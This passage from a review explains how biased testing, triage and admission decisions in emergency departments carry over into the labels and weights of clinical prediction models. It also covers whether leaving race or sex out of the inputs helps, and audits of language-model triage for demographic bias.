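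The weights differ here because the stricter threshold excludes only non-urgent patients. If the urgent patients had risks of 10%, 30% and 50% instead, the threshold would also exclude a third of group B's urgent patients. Urgency would then have the same weight in both groups under every label, though the predictions would still differ.

### What bias reversal depends on

Bias reversal doesn't make a model accurate or fair. In the example, the model predicts a 30% risk for non-urgent patients in group B, whose true risk is 14%. It would recommend more tests for the group that doctors had tested too little, but it would do so by overstating that group's risk.

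The result also depends on doctors having useful information that isn't in the record. If they decided whom to test from the record alone, tested and untested patients with the same record would be equally likely to have the disease. The record would then be enough to predict risk correctly among the tested patients, and no reversal would occur.

The effect of undertesting also depends on its cause. Rambachan and Roth assume that doctors judge risk correctly, apart from some random error, and then hold group B to a stricter standard. They note that stereotypes, or judgements that are noisier for one group, may lead to different conclusions. If poor access to care meant that only a random third of group B's non-urgent patients were tested, 14% of those tests would be positive, while the figure for group A would still be 20%. A model trained on tested patients would then give group B the lower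 prediction. The same amount of undertesting can therefore have opposite effects on the model, depending on whether it results from doctors' stricter standards or from poor access to care.

Rambachan and Roth checked their theorems with records of police stops in New York from 2008 to 2013. They took real searches and hid some of the results to simulate officers with different degrees of bias choosing whom to search. Greater bias against Black pedestrians lowered their predicted risk when the model used only the remaining searches, but raised it when the model predicted the search itself or counted people who weren't searched as carrying nothing. The simulation confirms the theorems on realistic data, but it doesn't show that real officers or doctors behave this way, because the researchers built the biased search threshold into it.

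The researchers' other main assumption is that the outcome itself is accurate. A test that misses more disease in one group would add label bias even among tested patients.

Selective testing can also distort an input's weight when demographic groups aren't involved. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* describes this for heart attack predictions from electrocardiograms. When a patient's electrocardiogram looks normal, a doctor may still test them because other signs are worrying. A normal electrocardiogram can then be associated with higher risk among tested patients, but not among untested patients. If doctors require stronger signs before testing one group than another, this distortion could also differ between groups.

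### Counting untested patients as healthy

Many developers count untested patients as healthy because they want a model that works for everyone, including patients whom doctors wouldn't normally test. Some disease definitions also require it. For example, common definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, depend on laboratory tests, so an untested patient can't meet them.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, studied what happens when doctors test groups at different rates. They call the difference in rates disparate censorship, and use "undertesting" for the case in which doctors test one group less at the same level of risk. The recorded label is

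recorded label = true disease × tested

where each term is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An untested patient therefore always has a label of 0. A model trained on such labels may underestimate the risk of an undertested group, and doctors who follow it will continue to test that group too little.

The researchers asked when undertesting makes a model rank patients by risk less accurately in one group than in the other. They assumed that the inputs contain every direct cause of the disease, and considered three situations:

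- If both groups have the same mix of inputs and the same risk at each input value, undertesting creates no gap. The model can't tell the groups apart, so the missing diagnoses lower its predictions for both.
- If the mix of inputs differs but the risks at each value are the same, undertesting the lower-risk group need not create a gap. Undertesting the higher-risk group can create a large one, because that group has more cases to miss.
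- If the risks at the same input values differ, there need be no gap as long as doctors rank patients within each group correctly and only set the threshold too high. The researchers call this the "parallel boundaries" assumption.

Their simulation results matched this analysis. When they undertested the lower-risk group, the two groups' AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01. The gap grew when they undertested the higher-risk group or made doctors rely on the wrong combination of signs.

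Undertesting changes a weight most directly when doctors rely on the wrong signs to decide whom to test. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens note that heart attacks can have different symptoms in women. Suppose 20% of women with chest pain and 20% of women with nausea are having a heart attack, but doctors test 90% of the first group and 30% of the second. If doctors choose at random within each group, and untested women are recorded as not having a heart attack, the recorded rates will be 18% and 6%. The model will then treat nausea as a third as dangerous as chest pain, although the actual risk is the same.

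The weights can be wrong even when the ranking results show a gap of zero. In the table above, a model trained with untested patients counted as healthy still correctly ranks urgent patients above non-urgent ones in both groups. But it underestimates the risk of non-urgent patients in group B and gives urgency too much weight there. AUROC can't detect these errors because it depends only on the order of the predictions.

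### Testing gaps in real emergency departments

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing*, measured testing at a hospital in Michigan and at Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital in the adult study by Coggan and colleagues. They paired visits by Black and white adults with the same age, sex, complaint and triage score. These are the Boston results:

| | White patients | Black patients |
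|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Admission | 37.7% | 35.0% |

The pattern was similar in Michigan, and also when the researchers left the triage score out of the matching. Blood cultures detect serious infections and troponin is a sign of heart damage, so counting untested patients as healthy could understate infections in Black patients but heart damage in white patients. No single direction of label bias applies to every model built from these records.

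The differences in testing are also small. Doctors ordered about 8% fewer blood cultures for Black patients than for matched white patients. If serious infections were equally common in both groups, and the missing tests would have been positive as often as the others, about 8% fewer infections would be recorded for Black patients. The shortfall in recorded infections would probably be smaller than that, since doctors tend to skip tests for patients who seem less likely to be ill. However, the matching used only a few characteristics, so the groups may have differed in how ill they were.

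The admission gap corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.89, closer to 1 than the 0.74 that Coggan and colleagues found at the same hospital. The studies matched patients differently, and the exact matching by Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues kept only about half of Black patients' visits. The gap is in the same direction in both studies, but its size is uncertain.

### Correcting labels for unequal testing

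*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) proposes a correction for disparate censorship. The method first trains a model on tested patients and separately estimates each patient's chance of being tested. It then uses the model's predicted probabilities as provisional labels for untested patients and retrains the model on everyone. During retraining, a penalty lowers the predictions for untested patients who had a high chance of being tested. The process repeats until the predictions stabilize.

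They compared methods in simulations, including one in which doctors tested one group twice as often although the disease was half as common in that group. Counting untested patients as healthy gave a median AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.815 for training only on tested patients and 0.787 for the correction. But the correction did better in the worst case. Its lowest AUROC was 0.768, compared with 0.623 for training only on tested patients, and its largest performance gap between groups was smaller.

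The researchers then used intensive care records from 5,301 Black and white patients to predict sepsis. Because about 90% of the patients had a blood culture, the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as correct and hid some of them to imitate biased testing. With the correction, the model had a median AUROC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the diagnoses, although some other methods had smaller gaps between groups.

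Chang and Wiens assume that the record contains everything relevant to the disease, which makes training on tested patients a sound method if there is enough data. Rambachan and Roth reach a different conclusion about the same method because they assume that doctors notice things the record leaves out. Their assumption is more realistic for an emergency department, where doctors examine patients before choosing tests. Chang and Wiens also assume that group makes no difference to disease once the inputs are known. This rules out an intrinsic difference from the start, so their correction can't help decide whether a group difference in weight is inherited or intrinsic.

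Repeated testing allows a different approach. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) treats each test result as evidence about an underlying disease that progresses whether or not anyone tests for it. In its clinical example, people with diabetes had about ten times the odds of getting a urine test used to detect kidney damage. For patients without diabetes, an ordinary model predicted too few diagnoses, and the ratio of observed to expected diagnoses was 1.55, where 1 is ideal. The correction brought the ratio to 1.01.

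Diabetes damages the kidneys, but it also leads to more testing, so an ordinary model can give it too much weight by including both effects in its estimate of risk. The same could happen with age, insurance or any other input that affects testing, and the excess weight would differ by group if doctors responded to that input differently in each group.

### Whether the model can distinguish the groups

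A model must be able to tell groups apart for biased labels to change its predictions for only one of them. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) tests this with medical images. The researchers relabelled 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative, trained models on the altered labels and measured their accuracy on the original ones. Accuracy did not fall significantly when the group was hard to identify from the images. The easier the mislabelled group was to identify, the more the models' accuracy fell for that group.

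If a model cannot identify the mislabelled group, the errors in that group's labels affect everyone's predictions. Suppose disease is equally common in both groups and the mislabelled group makes up a fifth of the patients. Removing 25% of that group's positive labels then lowers the overall recorded rate of disease by 5%. A model that can identify the group may instead lower that group's predictions by the full 25%.

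*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), which predicted breast density from mammograms, found that group size also matters. Its groups differed in imaging equipment, not in race or sex. Both studies created the label errors artificially, so they show how a known bias spreads through a model, but not how much bias real clinical labels contain.

### When inheritance is the default expectation

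A model normally inherits a disparity when its label records a decision for every patient and its inputs reveal the patient's group. The Boston admission model meets both conditions, since it learned from the outcome of every visit and had race as an input. If the doctors' decisions were biased, anyone who claims that the model is free of that bias should have to prove it. The same applies when developers use the amount of care as a label for need, or count untested patients as healthy after doctors have undertested one group. The weight of a particular input inherits the disparity only if the error in the label also varies with that input by a different amount in each group.

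A model trained only on the outcomes of patients whom doctors chose to test or admit doesn't necessarily inherit the disparity in those decisions. It may overstate the risk of a group that faced a stricter threshold, or understate it if the barriers had little to do with risk. Developers can't tell which from the size of the testing gap alone, so they need to know why some patients weren't tested.

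When the label is an outcome that hospitals can record for every patient, such as death within 30 days, biased decisions don't enter it directly. The Philadelphia warning model described earlier used a label close to this kind. But decisions about treatment can still affect the outcome. If doctors admit children from group A more readily and treat them sooner, fewer of those children will deteriorate. A model that doesn't account for the treatment will then underestimate the risk those children would have had without it.

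## Does leaving race or sex out of the inputs prevent it?

Developers often leave race or sex out of a model's inputs so that the model can't treat the groups differently. This practice, known as blinding, usually shrinks an inherited difference without removing it, because other inputs carry information about the patient's group. It also shrinks justified differences.

### How a model rebuilds the missing input

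Suppose doctors admit 50% of urgent patients in both groups, but 20% of non-urgent patients in group A and only 10% in group B. The triage score then has a weight of 30 percentage points in group A and 40 in group B. A developer leaves out group but includes insurance, which has no effect on the doctors. The two groups are the same size, and at both triage scores group B makes up 80% of patients with public insurance and 20% of those with private insurance. The model will learn these admission rates:

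| | Non-urgent | Urgent | Weight of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | 18% | 50% | 32 points |
| Public insurance | 12% | 50% | 38 points |

The score's weight now depends on the patient's insurance instead of their group. A boosted tree can learn this interaction between score and insurance on its own. The score's average weight is 33.2 points for patients in group A and 36.8 for patients in group B, so 3.6 points of the original 10-point difference remain.

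If the proxy features have no other connection with the decision, the share that remains is

share remaining = var(chance of being in group B, given the other inputs) / var(group)

In the example, the chance is 0.2 or 0.8, so its variance is 0.09. Group is 0 or 1 and has a variance of 0.25, so the share is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. The same formula applies when doctors use a stricter threshold for one group and the model lowers all of that group's predictions.

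Researchers usually report the strength of proxies as an AUROC for predicting group from the other inputs. If the two groups are the same size and the evidence about group follows a normal distribution in each, removing group from the inputs leaves about 18% of a disparity in place when the AUROC is 0.74. The share is about a third at 0.83 and about half at 0.90.

These figures are averages, and blinding also changes which patients the disparity affects. A group A patient with public insurance now gets the 38-point weight, while a group B patient with private insurance gets the 32-point weight.

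In the Boston children's model, distance from the hospital could have the same role as insurance. It was among the most important inputs, and the racial gap in admissions changed direction with distance. If Black and white children tend to live at different distances, the model could still learn to weight the triage score differently in each group without race as an input.

### Race in nursing notes

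Written notes contain many more possible proxies. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied nursing notes from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and Columbia University Medical Center in New York. They deleted explicit references to race, such as "Black" and "Caucasian", and at Columbia they also deleted area codes, neighbourhoods and hospital names. Models trained on the remaining text still distinguished Black from white patients with an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. When 42 physicians read a selection of the Boston notes, they guessed the patient's race correctly only 54% of the time, so a clinician checking the inputs would probably not notice the cues.

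Some cues were diseases that are more common in Black patients, such as sickle cell disease. Others depended on what nurses chose to record. Mentions of redness and bruising strongly predicted that a patient was white, possibly because nurses miss these signs on darker skin. The notes mentioned a husband for 64% of married white women and 50% of married Black women. Deleting the 25 most informative words for each race lowered the Boston AUROC only to 0.73.

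The researchers then tested whether a model would use these cues to copy a biased decision:

1. They took the redacted notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 white adults.
2. They gave a random half of the patients an imaginary condition that called for treatment.
3. They invented treatment decisions that favoured white patients. In one version, 80% of eligible white patients and 70% of eligible Black patients received the treatment.
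4. They trained a logistic regression to predict treatment from the notes and the condition, without race.

When the disparity in the decisions was 10 points, the model's recommendations differed by 3 points, and when it was 30 points, they differed by nearly 10. About a third of the disparity carried over, which is also the share the formula gives for an AUROC of 0.83.

Because the researchers assigned the condition at random, a difference in need could not explain the gap. But the regression had no interaction terms, so the condition's weight had to be the same for every race. The model could only lower the log-odds for patients whose notes resembled those of Black patients. The experiment therefore shows that a blinded model can inherit a gap in predictions, but not that it can inherit a difference in weights.

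### Race in vital signs

Numerical measurements can reveal race too. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict the race of intensive care patients across the United States from their heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation during the first 24 hours. The AUROC was 0.74 for 844 Black and 844 white patients matched on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness, and 0.78 for a smaller sample of 1,064 patients with exactly matched ages.

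The pulse oximeter was the most informative source about race. Its readings, combined with heart rate and breathing rate, gave an AUROC of 0.72. When the researchers replaced the oximeter readings with oxygen measurements from a line in the patient's artery, the AUROC fell to 0.60. The recording error described earlier therefore also makes the oximeter a proxy for race. However, a model that used only measurements from arterial lines still reached 0.64, so the oximeter isn't the only source of information about race.

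The matched sample is small, and the result didn't hold for every type of patient. Among those with heart failure, the best model reached an AUROC of only 0.57. The models also used a full day of repeated measurements, so the single set of vital signs available at triage would probably reveal less. Even at an AUROC of 0.74, vital signs would pass on only about a fifth of a disparity. The main concern is that vital signs, which a hospital can't reasonably remove from an admission model, add to the information in insurance, address and notes.

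### Biased labels and strong proxies

Proxies do the most damage when the labels are biased. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* measures this with models that never received the group as an input. As in the imaging studies described earlier, the researchers relabelled some of one group's positive cases as negative for training and tested the models on the original labels. They compared the models' sensitivity, the share of positive cases a model identifies, in each group. The table shows four of their eight comparisons.

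| Prediction task and groups compared | AUROC for predicting group | Sensitivity gap, original labels | Gap, 20% relabelled | Gap, all relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease on chest X-rays, by sex | 0.998 | 1 point | 9 points | 48 points |
| High income, by sex | 0.935 | 8 points | 21 points | 55 points |
| Skin disease in photographs, by skin tone | 0.895 | 9 points | 16 points | 28 points |
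| Employment, by race | 0.682 | 5 points | 5 points | 9 points |

The chest X-rays reveal a patient's sex almost perfectly, so leaving sex out of the inputs did not help. In the employment data, where the inputs were only weak proxies for group membership, the wrong labels lowered sensitivity in both groups and the gap between them barely grew.

These datasets differ in many ways besides the strength of their proxies, so the researchers also removed the strongest proxies one at a time from the income and employment data. The same label errors then produced smaller gaps. Removing proxies can therefore reduce the gaps, but it means removing many inputs, some of which may also carry information about need.

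### An admission model with and without race

The most direct evidence on admissions comes from the adult emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess, where Black and Hispanic patients had lower odds of admission than matched white patients. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of neural networks on the department's records, giving race to only one network in each pair. Both networks had the same starting values and the same sequence of training data, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 repetitions to reduce random differences.

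| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average prediction when race is added | +1.9 points | −3.1 points | −5.0 points |
| Sensitivity without race | 64.7% | 53.5% | 48.9% |
| Sensitivity with race | 65.4% | 43.2% | 38.9% |
| Specificity without race | 82.9% | 88.6% | 89.9% |
| Specificity with race | 82.1% | 92.9% | 94.3% |

Sensitivity here is the share of admitted patients whom the model predicted would be admitted, and specificity is the share of discharged patients whom it predicted would go home. Adding race made the model miss about 10 more of every 100 admitted patients among both Black and Hispanic patients. The AUROC hardly changed, from 0.838 to 0.839, and overall accuracy was the same, so a developer who looked only at those two figures would not see the additional misses.

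The SHAP analysis would not have revealed the problem either. Race contributed only modestly compared with the main complaint, age and triage score, but even a small shift in predictions can move many patients across a threshold.

Leaving race out didn't make the predictions equal for Black and white patients. Doctors admitted 43.5% of white patients and 28.4% of Black patients in the test data, a gap of about 15 points. If the model with race matched these rates on average, the model without race had a gap of about 10 points, based on the figures in the table. Some of that remaining gap may reflect differences in age, complaint and severity, so it isn't a measure of inherited bias.

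Both models learned from admission decisions, so the study can't show which one predicts need better. The lower sensitivity came with higher specificity, as it would if the hospital had raised the threshold for Black and Hispanic patients. This shift would reproduce doctors' mistakes if they had been sending home patients who needed a bed, but it could be partly correct if the patients' needs differed in ways the record doesn't show.

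### Changing the patient's group in a text

Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take the text of a triage note as input, so researchers can change only the words that identify a patient's group and see whether the model's triage score changes.

*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes swapping the patient's sex in records given to a model trained to imitate triage decisions at Bordeaux University Hospital in France. The female version of a record was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to receive the less urgent score. In US records from Beth Israel Deaconess, the difference was 2.2 points. These models learned from real triage decisions, so the small differences could be inherited from them.

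The gap disappeared when the researchers retrained the model on records with no references to sex. This is encouraging, but swapping the words for "man" and "woman" tests only the effect of those words. If nurses describe women's symptoms differently, those descriptions stay the same in both versions of a record, so the comparison can't detect their effect.

General-purpose models' answers can also depend on the patient's group, even though these models weren't trained on one particular hospital's decisions. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave five of them 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's sex and first name. The models changed their triage score in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. Two models gave the less urgent score to the female version more often than to the male version (for DeepSeek-V3.1, about twice as often).

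The effect of removing name, age and sex from the inputs depended on the model. For Gemini-3-Flash, the share of pairs with different scores fell from 11.7% to 0.5%. For DeepSeek-V3.1 it stayed at about 12%, but the differences no longer favoured either sex. For Nemotron-3-Super it rose from 43.8% to 63.5%. Without these details, the two versions of a case should be identical, so most of the remaining differences must come from the model scoring the same text differently. The direction of the differences is therefore better evidence of bias than their number.

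Blinding also reduced agreement with nurses' triage scores, slightly for Gemini-3-Flash and by about half for Nemotron-3-Super. Part of this loss may come from removing age, which is clinically relevant. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to ignore demographics left its bias against women almost unchanged.

Some changes in a model's triage scores have little to do with the group that an added phrase describes. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, added one fact about race, language, insurance or circumstances to children's triage cases and told the models to ignore such facts. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, still changed 16.0% of its scores, and a version that the researchers trained on triage cases changed 5.3%. But they compared each altered case with one that had no added fact, so a score could change even when the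 fact described an advantaged patient. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, likewise found that certain words shifted the predicted severity whether the phrase was positive or negative. To measure a group difference, researchers need to compare one group's version of a case with another's.

The style of a patient's message can affect a model's recommendation as much as the facts in it. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers rewrote patients' messages with a different sex, no reference to sex, or a more colourful or anxious tone. In cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation for both versions, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average after the rewriting, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0. If groups of patients tend to describe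 their symptoms differently, tone becomes a proxy for group membership that can't be removed by deleting a list of words.

A language model's bias can also differ in direction from clinicians' bias, so it isn't necessarily copied from them. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment in which Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models recommended urgent care more often when the case identified the patient as Black, whereas doctors in the two Boston hospitals admitted Black patients less often than similar white patients.

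### Which inputs to leave out

When labels are biased, race and sex aren't the only inputs that can make predictions worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* gives a mathematical condition for when to exclude an input. Let *Y* be the patient's true need and *Y*′ the recorded label. One model predicts *Y*′ from the inputs *X*, and a larger model also uses the input *Z*. The researchers compared the two models' average squared errors in predicting true need:

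error of larger model − error of smaller model = *V* − 2*C*

*V* is the extra variation that *Z* adds to the predictions, so it can't be negative. *C* is the average covariance between the larger model's predictions and true need among patients with the same *X*, so it is positive if predictions tend to rise with need among those patients. If *C* is zero or negative, the extra variation doesn't help, and the larger model is at least as bad as the smaller one.

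An input that enters the model linearly should be left out if, given the other inputs, its correlation with the recorded label and its correlation with true need have opposite signs.

A little algebra extends the rule. If *c* is the weight that the model learns for *Z* from the recorded label, and *d* is the correct weight for predicting need, including *Z* changes the error by an amount proportional to *c*(*c* − 2*d*). Including *Z* therefore also increases the error when *c* has the right sign but is more than twice as large as *d*.

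The researchers explain the rule with an example from policing. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences, and so may be less likely to offend again, but is still more likely to be arrested again because there are more police around. A model trained on arrests would use the neighbourhood to raise their predicted risk when it should lower it.

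Past medical costs can mislead a model in a similar way. Suppose two patients have the same recorded illnesses, but one has had easy access to care and high past costs. That patient will probably cost more next year too, but the other may be sicker, with illnesses that nobody has diagnosed.

The researchers tested this on a synthetic version of the data from Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the cost algorithm. They trained two models to predict future costs, one with 150 inputs and a smaller one with 128, which left out demographics and past costs. They checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. Whatever the size of the support programme, the smaller model selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients.

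This comparison doesn't show what leaving out race alone would do, since the models differed by 22 inputs. The original algorithm had no race input and was biased anyway. The comparison suggests that developers who have to use a biased label should look closely at inputs that mainly reflect access to care.

The rule is hard to apply because it depends on true need, which developers often can't observe. They can calculate an input's correlation with admission, but they have to measure need in at least some patients or make an assumption about it. An earlier version of *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* proves that adding information doesn't make predictions worse on average if the errors in the label are random and unrelated to the inputs. The case for leaving inputs out therefore depends on evidence that the label is biased.

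### What blinding takes away

Blinding can't separate an inherited difference from a justified one, because it produces the same model in either case. In the insurance example, it reduced the difference in weight from 10 points to 3.6. If the whole difference came from biased decisions, 3.6 points of bias remain, but if the whole difference was correct, blinding removed 6.4 points that should have stayed.

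As a rough guide, the extended rule implies that leaving group out of this model improves its predictions of need if less than half of the 10-point difference is justified, and worsens them if more than half is. In the colorectal cancer study, where the label was an outcome, the model without race gave family history a compromise weight that suited neither group.

Leaving out race or sex can also prevent a model from correcting errors in its inputs. If nurses rate Black children as less urgent than they are, a model that receives race and is trained on accurate outcomes could learn to correct for this. Without race, it could correct the error only as far as proxies for race allowed, and it would apply part of the correction to white children with similar records.

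Whether to leave race out of the Boston model depends on why doctors admitted fewer Black children than white children with similar records. If those Black children needed admission at least as often as the white children, race would push the predictions in the wrong direction, and the model would predict need better without it. If the white children were sicker in ways the records don't show, removing race could make the predictions worse.

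## Were the clinicians' decisions themselves mistaken?

A difference in weight is inherited only if clinicians treated the groups differently without a basis in need. A model trained on their decisions can't show whether they did, because it learns correct and mistaken decisions in the same way. Researchers have to compare the decisions with something else, such as a written rule, the care patients later received, or their outcomes. The evidence is better for triage scores than for admissions, and the two sets of findings are hard to reconcile.

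### Comparing patients with similar records

The Boston study used the most common approach, comparing decisions about patients with similar records. Economists call this a benchmark test. It can fail by adjusting for too few variables or too many, and *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) addresses both problems.

Omitted-variable bias arises when the decision-maker knows something that the researcher doesn't. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) gives an example from policing. If evasive behaviour reliably indicates contraband and is more common in one group, a benchmark test that omits it may find discrimination where there is none.

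In an emergency department, the missing information is usually about severity. Suppose 20% of white children and 10% of Black children with otherwise matching records have a complicated illness that the record doesn't capture. Doctors admit 60% of children with such an illness and 15% of the others, whatever their race. They then admit 24% of the white children and 19.5% of the Black children, an odds ratio of 0.77. The Boston researchers found the same ratio after full adjustment, but in this example no doctor has treated anyone unfairly. The hidden illness has to matter a lot to produce this ratio, since in the example it is twice as common in white children and makes admission four times as likely.

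Included-variable bias arises when researchers adjust for a variable that is itself biased. Suppose nurses see 100 Black and 100 white children with the same needs, and give an urgent score to 60 of the white children and 40 of the Black children. Doctors then admit half of the children with urgent scores and a tenth of the rest, so they admit 34 white children and 26 Black children. Comparing children with the same triage score would show no gap in admission rates.

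Leaving out the triage score discards some real information about severity, but including it can hide the nurses' errors.

*Identifying Patient Subpopulations with Significant Race-Sex Differences in Emergency Department Disposition Decisions* (Lin, Argon and colleagues, 2024) held the score constant by studying only patients with an ESI of 3. It used records of 93,987 Black and white adults at three emergency departments in the southeastern United States. At all three, doctors were most likely to admit white men and least likely to admit Black women. The other groups' odds of admission were 0.55 to 0.89 times those of white men.

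Lin and colleagues adjusted for age, complaint, insurance, chronic illness and crowding, but not for vital signs, so the white men may have been sicker than the adjustment could show. They also assumed that patients with the same triage score were about equally ill. If nurses under-triage Black patients, those with a score of 3 are sicker than white patients with the same score, and the odds ratios understate the gap at equal need.

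### Comparing decisions with a written rule

A written rule provides a standard that doesn't depend on how clinicians treated other patients. Romero Milà and colleagues (2026) applied a coded version of the ESI criteria to 1.4 million encounters at four emergency departments. The disparities were concentrated among patients whom the rule classified as lower risk. If those classifications are correct, the main problem is that nurses give unnecessarily urgent scores to some groups more than to others, not that they overlook emergencies.

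The researchers also simulated how using the rule would affect patients' length of stay. That matters to a hospital deciding whether to adopt the rule, but it doesn't show whether the nurse or the rule judged a patient's need correctly.

A departure from the rule isn't necessarily a mistake, because a coded version of the ESI can use only what someone recorded. A nurse who notices that a patient looks grey and sweaty may be right to overrule it. The rule can also be biased. If it relies on pulse oximeter readings that are too high in Black patients, it will put some of them in too low a risk group.

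*Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints* (Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues, 2023) covers 297,355 adult visits to an urban academic hospital where nurses sent patients to areas for low, middle or high acuity. Under a fixed protocol that left nurses no choice, patients with a stroke alert or a major heart attack all went to the high-acuity area, so there was no racial gap in where they were sent.

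Black patients had lower adjusted odds than white patients of going to the high-acuity area for complaints that depend on the patient's own account: 0.77 times the odds for chest pain, 0.79 times for shortness of breath and 0.83 times for pain of any kind. The researchers found no significant difference for fever, low blood pressure or confusion, but the 95% interval for confusion, 0.44 to 2.54, is too wide to rule out a large gap.

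Coggan and colleagues found a partly similar pattern in Boston admissions, with some of the widest gaps between Black and white children among those with vomiting (odds ratio 0.46) and abdominal pain (0.48). But the ratio was also low for fever (0.67), which a thermometer can confirm. Clinicians' discretion may explain why the gaps are widest for some symptoms, but that doesn't show which group's patients they judged wrongly.

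### Comparing triage scores with later care

Later care is a better indication of who was wrong. If nurses score a group as less urgent because its patients are less ill, those patients should need less care once a doctor has seen them.

Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*, found the opposite. They studied 249,829 adult visits to seven emergency departments in the northeastern United States for five common symptoms. They measured the intensity of each evaluation in work relative value units, which score a doctor's work by its effort and complexity. Scans and intravenous painkillers, for example, raise the total. These are the results for chest pain:

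| Chest pain | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average triage score (lower is more urgent) | 2.55 | 2.62 | 2.68 |
| Average work units, all patients | 3.55 | 4.32 | 4.13 |
| Average work units, patients with an ESI of 3 | 3.04 | 3.90 | 3.77 |

Nurses gave Black patients less urgent scores for four of the five symptoms, and Hispanic patients for all five. Yet doctors did more for Black patients with every symptom except falls, and more for Hispanic patients with three. Among patients with an ESI of 3, Black patients received more intensive evaluations for all five symptoms.

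The researchers compared simple averages, which don't adjust for other differences between the groups. The median age was 56 for White patients, 41 for Black patients and 35 for Hispanic patients. Older people with chest pain are more likely to have a dangerous cause, which could justify some of the difference in scores. But age can't easily explain why doctors did more for the younger groups, and most of the differences in scores persisted among patients under 50.

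Language is a more serious complication. Patients whose main language wasn't English also received less urgent scores for several symptoms and more intensive evaluations for most symptoms. A doctor who can't get a full history may order extra tests to compensate, so a more intensive evaluation doesn't always reflect greater medical need. This could explain much of the result for Hispanic patients, only about half of whom had English as their main language. It explains less of the result for Black patients, because English was the main language for 89% of them.

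The finding on intensity also needs confirmation. An earlier study, *Association of Race and Ethnicity With Triage Emergency Severity Index Scores* (Joseph, Landry and colleagues, 2022), found that white patients received more intensive evaluations.

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) used later care to classify individual scores as right or wrong. The study covered 5.3 million adult encounters at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California. Under its definitions, a nurse who scored a patient 3 had under-triaged the patient if staff later gave a life-saving treatment or certain critical drugs, and over-triaged the patient if the visit used fewer than two types of resource. Two clinicians reviewed each of 200 records without seeing the computer's classification, and agreed with it 96% of the time.

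| | White patients | Black patients | Adjusted relative risk, Black vs white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triaged | 3.1% | 4.0% | 1.18 (1.17–1.20) |
| Over-triaged | 26.0% | 34.6% | 1.05 (1.04–1.05) |

The adjustment included vital signs, age, chronic illness and hospital. Hispanic patients' adjusted risks were within about 1% of white patients' for both errors.

Nurses therefore made both kinds of error more often with Black patients. All else being equal, both errors mean the score should get less weight for these patients, but a non-urgent score lowered the Boston model's predictions more for Black children.

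These definitions still depend on what doctors chose to do. If doctors order fewer tests for Black patients who need them, some correct scores will look like over-triage and some under-triage will go unnoticed. The real excess of under-triage could then be larger than 18%, and the small excess of over-triage could disappear.

Clinicians may also have been unable to foresee what some of the under-triaged patients would need. Among patients given a 3 at triage who later received one type of critical drug, about half got concentrated sugar for low blood sugar, and more than half of those were taking insulin or a similar medicine. Their blood sugar may have fallen after triage.

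There is less evidence on children. MDedge's *How Common Is Pediatric Emergency Mistriage?* describes a study of more than a million children's visits in a northern California health system. Nurses over-triaged 58.5% of the visits and under-triaged 7.4%, and under-triage rates differed by race and ethnicity.

### Patients who moved to a higher level of care

Peitzman and colleagues measured under-triage differently. Among about 52,000 adults who ended their visit in the high-acuity area, they identified those who had started in a lower-acuity area. The adjusted odds of this were 1.47 times as high for Black patients as for white patients, and 1.27 times as high for Hispanic patients. The researchers conclude that nurses consistently underestimated these patients' needs.

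The comparison is weaker than it looks because the odds depend on how many patients went straight to the high-acuity area. Suppose nurses correctly send 19% of white patients and 15% of Black patients there on arrival, and another 1% of each group becomes sicker and moves there later. Among patients who end up there, 5.0% of white patients and 6.3% of Black patients started elsewhere. The odds ratio is then about 1.3 even though the nurses made no mistakes. Under-triage probably explains some of the 1.47, but perhaps not all of it.

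The researchers also adjusted for whether the patient was ultimately admitted. If doctors' admission decisions are biased, that adjustment introduces the included-variable problem described above.

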